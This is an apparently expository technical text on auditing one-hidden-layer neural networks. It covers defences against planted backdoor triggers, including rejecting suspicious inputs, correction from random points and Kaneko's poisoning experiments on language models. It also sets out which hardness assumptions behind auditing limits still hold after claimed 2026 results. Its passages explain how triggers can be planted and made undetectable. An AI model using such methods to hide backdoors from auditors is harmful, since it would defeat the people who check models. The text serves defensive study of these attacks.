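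Suppose V is 10 and ε is one in 100,000, so that each sample has 20,000 examples. The chance that a sample contains any altered input is at most 20 per cent. In all other samples, the labels match the original function exactly, so the alteration cannot affect the prediction. A prediction rule by Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth then errs at most about 0.05 per cent of the time. Voting over many samples keeps those with altered inputs from deciding the result, and the defender wins about 99.85 per cent of the time.

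The proof of the upper limit uses an attacker who takes V inputs that the class can label in every possible way. The attacker gives V − 1 of them probability ε each, puts the remaining probability on the last, and labels the V − 1 inputs by coin tosses. Flipping the label at x* produces a labelling that was just as likely to be the original, so the defender can only guess. The exception is when the random draw of x* gives the last input, where the attacker has no valid alteration.

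For a network with W weights and L layers of piecewise linear units, *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (2017) shows that the VC dimension is between constant multiples of WL log(W/L) and WL log W. With one hidden layer, it grows like W log W. A network with 100 inputs and 322 hidden units has 32,844 weights and biases, so its VC dimension V is around half a million if we ignore the constants. The defender is then guaranteed 99 per cent confidence only if the alteration affects fewer than about one input in 750 million. If it may affect one in 500,000, some attacker can ensure that the defender does no better than guessing. The extra unit 50 ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 20) from the first section acts on about one Gaussian input in 10⁴⁵, which is far rarer than either figure.

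### Learning gives defence, but defence does not give learning

The prediction rule above can take exponential time. Christiano and colleagues replace it with any efficient PAC learner and keep the rest of the argument, which shows that every efficiently learnable class is efficiently defendable. For a failure probability of δ, they set the learner's error and chance of failure to δ/12 each and take slightly more than 200 ln(1/δ) votes, or 922 votes when δ = 0.01. The alteration must also be rare enough that most of the learner's training sets miss it. If the learner needs a million examples, ε must be below about one in five million.

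The converse is false, at least when all programs can consult a shared random function. In that setting, Christiano and colleagues take a class of 2ⁿ functions whose values look like independent coin tosses. No efficient algorithm can learn this class. But any two of its functions disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker cannot find an altered function that rarely differs from the original, and a defender can win by always accepting.

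This example is unsatisfying because the attacker cannot plant a trigger within the rules. Christiano and colleagues fix this by giving each function one exceptional input, which its description openly lists with the corresponding output. The attacker can now always plant a trigger, but the defender can catch it by checking whether a given input is the exceptional one. The class is still too hard to learn. They conjecture that a similar example exists without the shared random function if one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert) exist.

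If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no efficient defender for the class of polynomial-size circuits can detect a planted trigger noticeably better than by guessing. Indistinguishability obfuscation is a way of rewriting programs so that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs was the source. The result holds even if the alteration changes the circuit's output on only one of its 2ⁿ inputs.

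### Decision trees: looking at the path

Decision trees are also easy to verify, and they show that a defender can sometimes work without learning anything. A decision tree checks one input bit at a time and follows the branch for each answer until it reaches a leaf, which gives the output. If the inputs are uniformly random bits, an input reaches a particular leaf at depth t with probability 2⁻ᵗ. The defender follows the path for the input it is given and rejects the input if the leaf is too deep.

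Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves and the defender accepts a 1 per cent chance of failure. The defender then rejects any input whose leaf has probability at most 0.01/1,000, or one in 100,000, which means the leaf is at depth 17 or more. An honest tree has at most 1,000 such leaves, and at most 1 per cent of inputs reach them, so false alarms are rare.

Suppose the attacker changes the output at x* while affecting fewer than one input in 10¹⁰. The original and altered trees disagree at x*, so they also disagree on every input that reaches the same two leaves as x*. An input reaches both leaves if it matches x* on every bit tested along the two paths, and the number of those bits is at most the sum of the leaves' depths. Fewer than one input in 10¹⁰ can match, so the depths must add up to at least 34. The trigger was random, so with 99 per cent probability its leaf in the original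 tree has depth 16 or less. Its leaf in the altered tree must then have depth 18 or more, and the defender rejects it.

This takes about as long as evaluating the tree once. Christiano and colleagues call such a defence mechanistic because it examines how the function computes its output. They suspect that similar defences exist for other piecewise constant functions. However, an example by Thomas Read shows that looking for unusual activity is not always enough. Read altered the formula "xₙ and xₙ₋₁" so that its output changes on only one of the 2ⁿ inputs, yet on a random input every gate still receives each combination of values with probability at least 1/8.

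The same difficulty arises with one hidden layer. Each unit in a narrow bump at zero switches on for about half of all Gaussian inputs, so no single unit looks unusual. The units' combined on-off pattern inside the bump is rare, but so is almost every pattern in a wide network. If 100 units switch on independently half the time, each pattern has probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, whether or not anyone planted a trigger.

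### What is undecided for one hidden layer

None of these theorems settles whether one-hidden-layer ReLU networks are efficiently defendable. The defender cannot rely on a general learner, because the attacker chooses the distribution and learning these networks on arbitrary distributions is hard under the cryptographic assumptions described earlier. Defence may still be possible, since unlearnable classes can be defendable.

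The result about circuits does not show that one-hidden-layer networks lack an efficient defence, because a smaller class gives the attacker fewer functions to choose from. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether circuits of logarithmic depth are efficiently defendable. Such circuits can add, multiply and compare numbers, so they can compute any one-hidden-layer network on bit inputs with a threshold on its output. An efficient defence for these circuits would therefore also work for those networks, but a proof that no such defence exists might not apply to them. The 2022 impossibility result concerns judging a network without a particular input, so it does not settle whether a defence is possible when the defender is given one.

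Defence is more promising when the inputs are known to be Gaussian, because the defender can run the network to get exact labels, and the lattice-based hardness theorem for one hidden layer requires noisy or rounded ones. A polynomial-time algorithm can learn networks with positive output weights and no biases from Gaussian examples. For these networks, the voting argument gives an efficient defence when the weights are of moderate size and the alteration affects few enough inputs. Recovering the network exactly from queries doesn't help, because the copy would include the trigger.

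### Removing a trigger without finding it

The auditor may not need to know whether a trigger exists. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compute a corrected output from the network's outputs at other, random inputs. Their method works with or without a trigger and does not require the weights.

The idea goes back to work on self-correcting programs in the 1980s. Suppose a program P should multiply a number from 0 to 16 by 3 and return the remainder after division by 17. Somebody has altered it to return 2 at the input 5, where the correct answer is 15. We can pick a random shift u from 0 to 16 and compute P(5 + u) − P(u), again taking remainders. With u = 4, this gives P(9) − P(4) = 10 − 12 = −2, whose remainder is 15. The calculation uses the altered input only when u is 0 or 5, so 15 of the 17 possible shifts give the right answer. Repeating it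 with new random shifts and taking the most common result removes the error, even if we don't know that 5 was the trigger.

This works because the true function is linear, so subtracting its value at u from its value at 5 + u gives its value at 5, and because each query, taken alone, is a uniformly random input, so it rarely lands on an altered one.

The second fact fails for real-valued inputs in a bounded region, because a shifted point may fall outside the region or in a part that the attacker has altered. Goldwasser and colleagues instead draw two points on a line through the input in question, so that each is uniformly distributed over the region. They extrapolate linearly from the outputs at these points to estimate the output at that input, repeat this many times, and take the median of the estimates.

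This method loses precision because it can magnify errors in the network's outputs. In a ball with 100 dimensions, almost all the volume is near the surface, so the two points are usually close together and far from a trigger at the centre. If their distances from the centre are 0.99 and 0.98, the estimate is 99 times the output at the nearer point minus 98 times the output at the farther one. Output errors of 0.001 can then produce an error of 0.197 in the estimate. To guarantee an error of at most δ with n input dimensions, the theorem requires the network to be within δ/(20n) of the correct label on at least 99 per cent of typical inputs. For n = 100 and δ = 0.1, that is 0.00005. If the noise in the true labels is harmless, a refined method that also uses some clean examples loses less precision.

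The guarantee holds under two conditions. First, the network must be accurate on typical inputs, which the auditor can test with a modest number of clean examples. The guarantee requires nothing else of the network. Second, the true labels must be close to a linear function (or, in another version of the theorem, a low-degree polynomial), with inputs uniform over a known convex region. Goldwasser and colleagues treat this second condition as a security assumption about the world, because in general the auditor cannot test it. The attacker may choose the trigger but not the true function, unlike in the game of Christiano and colleagues.

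The method can fail when the true function has a kink. If the true function is |x| between −1 and 1 and the input being tested is −0.5, the correct values at the points 0.5 and 1 are 0.5 and 1. The straight line through them gives −0.5 at the tested input instead of 0.5. The theorems therefore do not cover true functions that are themselves general one-hidden-layer ReLU networks.

Correcting a model can be easier than learning the function again only under some assumption of this kind. If the true function has no structure, its values at other inputs give no information about its value at the one in question. With the right structure, correction can be much faster than relearning. For yes-or-no functions of n uniformly random bits that are polynomials of degree log n, Goldwasser and colleagues can produce an entire clean model in polynomial time if the suspect model errs on few enough inputs.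 Theorists conjecture that learning such functions from random examples alone takes longer than polynomial time.

### Comparing the remedies

The 2022 impossibility result depends on the trainer controlling the random numbers used in training. A client can prevent this by supplying the numbers or by having several servers, at least one of them honest, generate them jointly. The trainer then proves that it ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data. Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) note that such proofs require considerably more computation than the training itself. They also suit a client who is buying computing power better than one who is buying expertise and may have no algorithm to prescribe.

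Honestly generated random numbers do not protect against poisoned data, where an attacker plants the trigger through the training examples. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that an attacker who can plant the trigger only through the labels cannot use cryptography to hide the trigger condition. If training on labelled examples installs the condition, an auditor with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same training procedure and recover the condition equally well.

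Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret was a single position in the input, the attacker's success and the auditor's reconstruction improved together. When the condition was as hard to learn as Learning with Rounding, both stayed at chance. The theorem does not cover attackers who tailor the training inputs to the trigger, choose the random numbers or edit the weights. The auditor also needs examples showing which inputs set off the trigger, and the weights do not provide these examples.

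Retraining from scratch on clean data removes any dependence on the suspect network but repeats all the work of learning. A few more steps of gradient descent would take less computation, but Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) proved that some planted triggers survive them. Randomized smoothing, which averages the network's outputs over slightly perturbed copies of the input, also takes less computation than retraining. It helps if the auditor knows how large a change the trigger makes to an input, but an attacker can defeat it by altering the whole neighbourhood of the target (MIT lecture notes, 2026).

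| Remedy | What the auditor needs | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled randomness with proof of training | An agreed algorithm and trusted random numbers | The network is what honest training gives on that data, including any poison in it |
| Retraining from scratch | Clean data and the full cost of training | Nothing carries over from the old network |
| A few more training steps | Some clean data | Nothing in general |
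| Rejecting suspicious inputs | The weights, an efficiently learnable class and a rare alteration | Catches a random trigger with high probability |
| Correction from random points | An accurate network and a true function close to linear or a low-degree polynomial | A nearly correct output at every input, with high probability |
| Randomized smoothing | A bound on how much the trigger changes an input | Protection only against triggers within that bound |

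Retraining a one-hidden-layer network with about 30,000 weights usually takes little computing, so an auditor with trustworthy data has little reason to prefer a remedy that works only under more conditions. An auditor whose only labelled data came from the seller has a harder problem, because retraining on that data could plant the same trigger again.

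## Checking the assumptions behind a hardness claim

Many limits on auditing hold only if some other problem is hard. A seller who says that nobody can learn its network from a log is assuming that certain lattice problems are hard, and a consultant who says that no verifier can do much better than enumeration is assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). ETH was shown to be false in October 2026, and a month later Anthropic published a fast quantum algorithm for some lattices similar to those the seller relies on. Anyone judging an audit therefore needs a way to check which limits still hold.

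A short procedure is enough for most such claims:

1. Name the assumption. "Verification is NP-hard" is a theorem and assumes nothing, but "no polynomial-time verifier exists" also requires P ≠ NP.
2. Ask whether the assumption concerns the worst case or random instances. If P ≠ NP, some networks are hard to verify, but perhaps not the one being audited.
3. Ask which computers it covers. Many lattice assumptions exclude quantum algorithms as well as classical ones. That is more than a claim about an auditor with an ordinary computer needs, and a stronger assumption is easier to refute.
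4. Ask how precise a running time it specifies. If somebody finds an algorithm that takes 2^√n steps, the assumption that a problem has no polynomial-time algorithm survives, but the assumption that it takes exponential time does not.
5. Suppose the assumption is false, and work out what remains. A reduction shows that if problem A is hard, so is problem B. If A turns out to be easy, B may still be hard, but the reduction is no longer a reason to think so.

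### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

A 3-SAT formula with n variables has 2ⁿ possible assignments. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed that no algorithm can do fundamentally better than trying them all, in the sense that for some constant c > 0 every algorithm takes at least 2^(cn) steps. The OpenAI algorithm that refutes this works for clauses of any fixed length and even counts the satisfying assignments. According to Lance Fortnow's account on the blog Computational Complexity, its running time is a polynomial multiplied by

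2^(O(n log log n / √(log n))).

The exponent is n multiplied by a factor that tends to zero as n grows, so it eventually falls below cn for every constant c > 0. But the factor shrinks very slowly. If the hidden constant is 1 and the logarithms are to base 2, the factor is 4/√16 = 1 for a formula with 2¹⁶ = 65,536 variables, so the algorithm is no faster than trying every assignment. The factor is 6/8 at 2⁶⁴ variables and one half at 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷, variables. The formulas that verifiers solved in the 2026 competition had at most 100 variables.

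The refutation of ETH removes the support for a lower bound on verification time. Under ETH, finding k mutually joined vertices in a graph with N vertices takes time at least N to a power proportional to k. The clique construction by Froese and colleagues (2026) extends this bound to verification, with the number of inputs, d, in place of k. Nobody has refuted the bound for verification, and Fortnow points out that a false hypothesis can have true consequences. But whether the exponent could instead grow like √d for some verifier is now an open question. For 100 inputs, that would mean N¹⁰ instead of N¹⁰⁰.

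### Why no faster verifier follows

To use the new algorithm on an ordinary network, an auditor would first have to translate the network into a formula, which adds variables. A network with 50 inputs, 50 hidden units and 16-bit weights has at most 2⁵⁰ on-off patterns to enumerate. Its formula needs variables for the 50 on-off choices and for the intermediate bits of the arithmetic that checks them. The hidden layer alone involves 2,500 multiplications. At a low estimate of 100 new variables per multiplication, the formula has 250,000 variables, and the algorithm would take about 2^246,000 steps, assuming a hidden constant of 1.

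Fortnow gives the same reason why the algorithm doesn't help with other well-known problems in NP, such as finding the shortest tour through a list of cities. Bernardo Subercaseaux observed that the algorithm slightly speeds up the simulation of any machine that guesses an answer and checks it. But the saving is relative to the machine's whole running time, which for a verifier includes both guessing 50 bits and solving a linear program.

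An auditor who recognises that a network was built from a 3-SAT formula can read off the formula and skip the translation. Even then, the algorithm is faster than trying every assignment only if the formula is enormous.

The refutation also does not contradict an assumption about the closely related problem of refuting random K-SAT formulas. Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz based their 2016 result on learning halfspaces on this assumption. They assumed only that no polynomial-time method can refute these formulas, and the new algorithm takes far longer than polynomial time.

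### What happens to W[1]

The proof that verification is W[1]-hard does not use ETH. But the conclusion that verification is not fixed-parameter tractable in the number of inputs also requires that some problem in W[1] is not fixed-parameter tractable. ETH implies this, so the failure of ETH weakens the case for the conclusion.

The connection runs through a smaller class called M[1], which contains every fixed-parameter tractable problem and lies inside W[1]. Its defining problem is 3-SAT on miniature formulas. The instance has size N, the formula has only k log₂ N variables, and k is the parameter. Trying every assignment takes 2^(k log₂ N) = Nᵏ steps. The new algorithm multiplies the exponent by a factor ε that shrinks as the formula grows, which gives N^(kε) steps. There are two cases:

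- If N is large enough compared with k, then kε is below 1, and the algorithm takes at most N steps, apart from a polynomial factor.
- If N is smaller than that, its size is bounded by some function of k, and so is the running time.

Either way, the running time is at most a function of k times a polynomial in N, so Miniature 3-SAT and every other problem in M[1] are fixed-parameter tractable.

This argument does not extend to W[1], as the clique problem shows. To look for five mutually joined vertices among 1,000, we can encode the choice in 50 variables, ten bits for each vertex. But the formula also has to rule out every pair of vertices that no edge joins. Each such condition involves 20 variables, and splitting it into clauses of three adds 17 new ones. There are ten pairs of positions and, in a graph with few edges, nearly a million ways to fill each pair with unjoined vertices, so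 the formula ends up with about 170 million variables instead of 50. Leaving the clauses long doesn't help, because their length grows with the graph and the algorithm requires a fixed length.

Theorists can therefore still reasonably believe that W[1] contains problems that are not fixed-parameter tractable. The main evidence is now that nobody has found a fixed-parameter algorithm for clique or any other W[1]-hard problem.

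### From GapSVP to learning

The theorem that one-hidden-layer networks are hard to learn from Gaussian examples rests on a chain of reductions. It starts from GapSVP, the approximate shortest vector problem. Each link turns a fast algorithm for one problem into a fast algorithm for an earlier one:

| A fast algorithm for | gives one for | Kind of reduction | Who proved it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning one-hidden-layer networks | CLWE | Classical | Li and colleagues, 2024 |
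| CLWE | GapSVP | Quantum | Bruna and colleagues, 2020 |
| CLWE | LWE | Classical | Gupte and colleagues, 2022 |
| LWE | GapSVP | Quantum | Regev, 2005 |
| LWE | GapSVP, in a much smaller dimension | Classical | Brakerski and co-authors, 2013 |

Because the reduction in the second row is quantum, any chain that uses it turns a fast learner into a quantum algorithm for GapSVP, which is surprising only if quantum computers cannot already solve GapSVP. The classical chain, which uses the translation by Gupte and colleagues and the last row, reaches only lattices of dimension about √d for a network with d inputs. For 10,000 inputs, that is about 100, ignoring constants, and researchers already find short vectors in lattices of that size. The classical chain is therefore good evidence about how difficulty grows with the number of inputs, but it gives little assurance that a network of any particular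 size is hard to learn.

The chain also determines the approximation factor in GapSVP. The reduction by Bruna and colleagues gives a factor of about d/τ, where τ is the size of the CLWE error. Li and colleagues have to hide that error under the noise in the network's outputs, which has standard deviation σ. For a learner that uses m examples, τ must be well below σ/m, so the factor is at least about dm/σ. If σ is 1/d and the learner uses d² examples, the factor is about d⁴. Learners that use more examples solve an easier version of GapSVP. This doesn't matter if GapSVP is hard for every polynomial factor, but it would matter if an attack worked only above some factor.

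### Two failed attacks on all lattices

Yilei Chen announced an attack of this kind in April 2024. *Quantum Algorithms for Lattice Problems* (Chen, 2024) described a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for LWE with certain parameters. Through Regev's reduction, it would also have solved GapSVP on every n-dimensional lattice to within a factor of about n^4.5. Earlier polynomial-time algorithms achieved only factors exponential in n, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson explained in *That IACR preprint* (2024).

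Chen's algorithm did not work. On 19 April, nine days after the date on the paper, Aaronson reported that somebody had found a bug and Chen had withdrawn the claim. If the algorithm had worked, the learning theorem with σ = 1/d would have applied only to learners that use fewer than about d^2.5 examples, or 100,000 when d is 100.

The next claim came from Daniel Simon of Amazon Web Services, known for one of the earliest quantum algorithms. On 3 August 2026 he submitted a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for the dihedral coset problem. In this problem, a quantum computer receives many states, each combining two numbers, x and x + s, where x is chosen at random for each state and s is always the same. The task is to find s. Measuring a state reveals only one of its two numbers, which alone gives no information about s.

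Regev showed in 2002 how to turn the unique shortest vector problem into a problem of this type. A correct algorithm would therefore have threatened lattice hardness assumptions in general, including those behind the learning theorems. *Is Some Lattice-Based Post-Quantum Cryptography Broken?* (fprox, 2026) reports that a cryptographer was questioning one of the lemmas by 9 August and that a refutation had been published by 15 August. The algorithm does not solve the problem in polynomial time.

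### What Anthropic's papers prove

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic released four papers on lattices, with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them. An internal research version of its Claude model had found the results. According to *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026), one paper describes an attack and the other three support the security of lattice-based encryption.

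The attack is a quantum algorithm for module lattices, which have a repeating structure that makes encryption more efficient. In the simplest ones, each vector lists the coefficients of a polynomial, and products are replaced by their remainders after division by xⁿ + 1, where n, called the degree, is a power of two. Multiplying by x moves each coefficient one place to the right, except the last, which moves to the front with its sign changed. If (3, 1, 4, 2) is in such a lattice, so is (−2, 3, 1, 4). A single short vector therefore gives n vectors of the same length. A module lattice of rank k has k blocks of n coordinates, and the same shift applies to all the blocks at once.

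Anthropic showed the results in advance to a panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG). The panel's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives the running time as n^(poly(k) log n), apart from polynomial factors, where n is the degree and k is the rank. For a fixed rank, this is n^(O(log n)), which is called quasi-polynomial because the exponent grows only logarithmically with n. With a hidden constant of 1, a degree of 256 would take 256⁸ = 2⁶⁴ steps, and a degree of about a million would take 2⁴⁰⁰, far fewer than the 2^1,000,000 steps of an exponential algorithm.

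CIRG estimates that using the algorithm to attack even the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two US encryption and signature standards that use module lattices, would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. Both standards keep the degree at 256 and raise the rank for more security, but the algorithm's advantage appears as the degree grows. Ryan (2026) likewise writes in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the structure becomes a weakness only at extremely large degrees.

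The running time is exponential in a polynomial of the rank, which also indicates why the attack does not carry over to unstructured lattices. We can describe any N-dimensional lattice as a module lattice of degree 1 and rank N, but the running time is then exponential in a polynomial of N. In a later comment quoted in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026), Aaronson stresses this dependence on the rank and says that the effect on encryption may depend strongly on whether anyone can improve it.

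According to CIRG, Anthropic found no better quantum attack on the unstructured systems that cryptographers commonly use, and no better classical attack on either kind. The paper's title might suggest a broader attack because it also names "integral lattices". In standard usage, these are lattices in which every inner product is a whole number, and rescaling turns any lattice with rational coordinates into one. A quasi-polynomial algorithm for all integral lattices would therefore work on unstructured lattices too.

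### Does CLWE depend on structured lattices?

The learning theorems need only the unstructured case. Bruna and colleagues turn an algorithm for CLWE into one that solves GapSVP on *every* lattice. An attack would also have to work on every lattice to undermine the theorem, and a fast algorithm for module lattices does not. The examples in CLWE have no repeating structure either, since each input is an independent Gaussian vector. The version of LWE that Gupte and colleagues start from also lacks repeating structure.

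Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, concludes that two structured versions of LWE can no longer be considered hard for quantum computers, though generic LWE apparently still can. CIRG goes further, treating the findings as meaningful evidence for the security of unstructured systems, partly because some of the other papers strengthen their theoretical foundation. However, failing to refute an assumption is weaker evidence than proving it, and ETH was refuted after 27 years.

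Two recent results for classical computers come closer to affecting the learning theorems, but only where finer differences in running time matter. *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples* (Hu, 2026) gives an algorithm that solves unstructured LWE in time 2^(Θ(n/ln ln n)), slightly less than exponential. It works when the modulus is polynomial in n and the errors are smaller than any fixed power of n, or when the errors are polynomial and the modulus is somewhat larger than polynomial. Neither case covers Regev's reduction from lattice problems with polynomial factors, which needs both the modulus and the errors to be polynomial.

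Hu's result therefore doesn't contradict Tiegel's assumption that no quantum algorithm solves those lattice problems in time 2^(o(n)). But that assumption is easier to refute than the one Li and colleagues use, because a slightly subexponential algorithm for the right parameters would disprove it without disproving theirs.

The other result applies the method behind the ETH refutation to structured LWE. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026) is an exposition that ChatGPT wrote with prompting from the cryptographer Nigel Smart. It derives a slightly subexponential attack when the secret consists of bits and the errors are small. The attack needs a compact encoding of ring multiplication, one that grows in proportion to n for a fixed number of examples and bits. An unstructured problem with n examples has n² independent coefficients, so a direct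 encoding would grow at least as fast as n², and the resulting bound would be worse than trying all 2ⁿ secrets. Even for structured LWE, the method would help only at sizes that the exposition describes as astronomical.

### If unstructured lattices fell to quantum computers

If somebody found a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for GapSVP on every lattice and every polynomial factor, the theorem by Li and colleagues would remain true. But it would no longer be evidence that learning is hard, because it shows only that a fast learner yields a quantum algorithm for GapSVP. The same goes for the cosine result by Song and colleagues, Tiegel's result on halfspaces, Klivans and Sherstov's result from Regev's second encryption scheme, and *Information Loss Is All You Need*, which concerns two hidden layers.

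Auditors with ordinary computers would not benefit directly. The classical chain of reductions would still show that a fast classical learner gives a fast classical algorithm for GapSVP, though in a smaller dimension. Klivans and Sherstov's result from Regev's first scheme would also still hold, because that reduction does not need a quantum computer. Tiegel's precise bound would need a new assumption about classical computers.

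An auditor with a large quantum computer, however, could use the new algorithm to solve LWE, because known reductions also run from LWE to lattice problems. That might make the triangle-wave networks learnable from a log, even one published years earlier. A provider that publishes a log today and relies on lattices to keep its network secret is therefore assuming that lattice problems will remain hard for future algorithms as well as present ones.

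If a quantum algorithm broke the lattice assumptions, the assumptions about random K-SAT formulas and local pseudorandom generators would be unaffected, because they have no connection to lattices. Learning one-hidden-layer networks from arbitrary inputs, or from independent biased bits, would therefore still appear hard even for quantum computers. The evidence for hardness would weaken most for Gaussian inputs. For one-hidden-layer networks on those inputs, the only remaining evidence against quantum learners would be the lower bounds from 2020, which apply only to learners that use correlational queries.

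Verification would remain NP-hard, because the translation from 3-SAT to networks doesn't involve lattices. The new algorithm probably wouldn't solve 3-SAT either, since GapSVP with a factor of √n or more is probably not NP-hard. Quantum computers can search any list faster with Grover's algorithm, which finds one item among 2⁵⁰ in about 2²⁵ steps. This halves the exponent, but the time is still exponential in the number of units.

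If P = NP, nearly all the hardness claims would fail. Verification would take polynomial time, and so would finding a small network that fits a log, which is enough for learning. Only results that don't rely on unproven hardness assumptions, such as the bounds on correlational queries, would still hold.

The table applies the procedure to the main hardness results. "GapSVP falls" means that a polynomial-time quantum algorithm solves it on every lattice.

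| Conclusion | Assumption | Type of assumption | Status in December 2026 | If GapSVP falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No polynomial-time verifier, or estimate of the maximum within any factor (Sälzer and Lange; Froese and colleagues, 2024) | P ≠ NP | Worst case, classical | Stands | No change |
| No verifier that is fixed-parameter tractable in the number of inputs (Froese and colleagues, 2026) | Some problem in W[1] is not fixed-parameter tractable | Worst case, classical | Stands, with less support | No change |
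| Verification takes time N to a power proportional to d (Froese and colleagues, 2026) | ETH | Worst case, classical, exponential time | Assumption refuted, conclusion open | No change |
| A polynomial number of pattern checks cannot settle whether a universal trigger exists, with two hidden layers (Wurm) | The polynomial hierarchy does not collapse | Worst case, classical | Stands | No change |
| Intersections of halfspaces are hard to learn (Klivans and Sherstov) | Lattice problems with factor about n^1.5 are hard | Worst case; classical for Regev's first scheme, quantum for the second | Stands | The version from the first scheme survives against classical learners |
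| Intersections of slightly more than log n halfspaces are hard to learn (Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz) | Random K-SAT is hard to refute | Average case, classical | Stands | No change |
| One-hidden-layer networks are hard to learn from arbitrary inputs or biased bits (Daniely and Vardi) | Local pseudorandom generators exist | Average case, classical | Stands | No change |
| One-hidden-layer networks are hard to learn from fair bits (Chen and colleagues, 2022) | Learning with Rounding is hard | Average case, classical | Stands | Survives at best against classical learners |
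| Intersections of slightly more than log log N halfspaces are hard to learn (Tiegel) | Lattice problems take exponential time | Worst case, quantum, exponential time | Stands | Needs a new assumption about classical computers |
| One-hidden-layer networks are hard to learn from noisy Gaussian examples (Li and colleagues) | GapSVP is hard for every polynomial factor | Worst case, quantum | Stands | Survives against classical learners, from lattices of smaller dimension |
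| Learners limited to correlational queries fail on Gaussian inputs (2020 bounds) | None | None | Theorem | No change |
| Some planted triggers are undetectable from the weights (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues) | CLWE or another average-case problem is hard | Average case, classical | Stands | The CLWE version survives at best against classical auditors |
| No efficient defence for polynomial-size circuits (Christiano and colleagues) | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist | Average case, classical | Stands | Depends on how the obfuscation works |

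## Choosing a restricted class that can be audited

Even if P ≠ NP and every lattice assumption holds, so that nobody can efficiently audit every one-hidden-layer network, a developer can choose a network from a smaller class, and several such classes have fast, exact audits. The hardness results therefore do not imply, as the inference in the first section claimed, that no useful class of networks can be audited in the worst case. The smaller classes differ in how much accuracy the developer gives up by using them.

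### Why hardness stops at smaller classes

If a class is hard to audit, so is every class that contains it, as the first section explained. But a smaller class inside a hard one may be either hard or easy to audit. For example, 3-SAT is NP-hard, but a polynomial-time algorithm solves the same problem when every clause has only two variables.

The inference therefore depends on its other premise, that every useful class contains all one-hidden-layer networks. A bank that scores loan applications needs one network that predicts defaults well enough, and has no use for networks that encode 3-SAT formulas. Whether a class is useful depends on the task and the accuracy required. If the task is to predict defaults with an error rate below 5 per cent, a class is useful if it contains a network that does this and the developer can find that network.

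NP-hardness also does not apply to a single network. For one network and one property, the answer is either yes or no, so a program that just prints "yes" or one that just prints "no" is a fast and correct audit. The hard part is finding out which program is correct, and how long that takes depends on the network. For the two trained safeNLP networks in the 2026 competition, the best verifiers needed at most 20 seconds per question.

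### Few inputs, few units or few directions

One-hidden-layer networks with at most five inputs are a counterexample to the inference. Region enumeration gives the right answer for all of them, and the number of regions grows roughly as the fifth power of the number of hidden units. These networks are useful for some tasks, since a controller may need only a few measurements.

More hidden layers raise the exponent. Froese and colleagues (2026) show that enumeration takes about n^(Hd) steps, up to a polynomial factor, for a network with d inputs and H hidden layers of n units each. With three inputs and 50 units per layer, one layer creates at most 20,876 regions. A second layer can split each of these into up to 20,876 smaller ones, for a total of up to 436 million. Solving a linear program for each region would then take up to five days at one millisecond per program. With a third layer,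 it could take almost 300 years.

Limiting the number of hidden units works for any number of inputs. A network with 20 units has at most 2²⁰ on-off patterns, or about a million. Solving one linear program per pattern answers any threshold question, which takes 17 minutes at the same speed. Each additional unit doubles the time, so 30 units take 12 days and 40 take 35 years. The drawback is that the output of a 20-unit network can bend at most 20 times along any straight line.

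A network with many inputs and many units can still be audited if the developer limits what the units depend on. If a network has 1,000 inputs but its 50 hidden units all depend only on the same three weighted sums of them, the switching surfaces divide a three-dimensional space, so there are again at most 20,876 regions. The developer can also restrict each unit to a single input. The output is then a sum of separate curves, one for each input, and the auditor can maximise each curve on its own. With 1,000 inputs and ten units per input, that takes at most 12,000 evaluations.

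How much accuracy this last restriction sacrifices depends on the task. Suppose the bank wants the larger of two risk measures. The maximum of two inputs is 0 at (0, 0) and 1 at (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1). For any sum of separate curves, the outputs at (0, 0) and (1, 1) have the same total as those at (0, 1) and (1, 0). For the maximum, these totals are 1 and 2, so every such sum is wrong by at least ¼ at one of the four points. If an error of that size is acceptable for the task, the restriction may not matter.

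### Input-convex networks

An input-convex network has no negative weights after the first layer. With one hidden layer, those are the output weights. Each unit can then only bend the output upwards, so the network computes a convex function, meaning its graph never rises above the line segment between any two of its points.

An auditor can find the lowest output of such a network over a box with a single linear program. It has a variable tⱼ for each hidden unit, with the constraints tⱼ ≥ 0 and tⱼ ≥ wⱼ·x + bⱼ, and minimises the sum of the aⱼtⱼ. Because the output weights are positive, the minimisation pushes each tⱼ down until it equals the unit's true output. A negative output weight would push tⱼ up without limit, so this doesn't work for general networks. Das, Froese and colleagues (2026) note in *Parameterized Complexity of $L_p$-Lipschitz Constants for Input Convex Neural Networks* that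 finding the minimum also takes polynomial time for deeper input-convex networks.

The answer comes with a short proof, too. ReLU(z) is at least λz for any λ between 0 and 1, so choosing one λ for each unit gives a linear formula that never exceeds the output. Take

f(x) = ReLU(x) + 2 ReLU(1 − x).

With λ = 1 for the first unit and λ = ½ for the second, the formula gives x + (1 − x) = 1, so the output never falls below 1. The output equals 1 at x = 1, so the bound is exact. For an input-convex network, linear programming duality guarantees that some choice of λ values gives an exact bound. A reviewer needs one λ per hidden unit to check the claim, whereas nobody knows of short safety proofs for networks in general.

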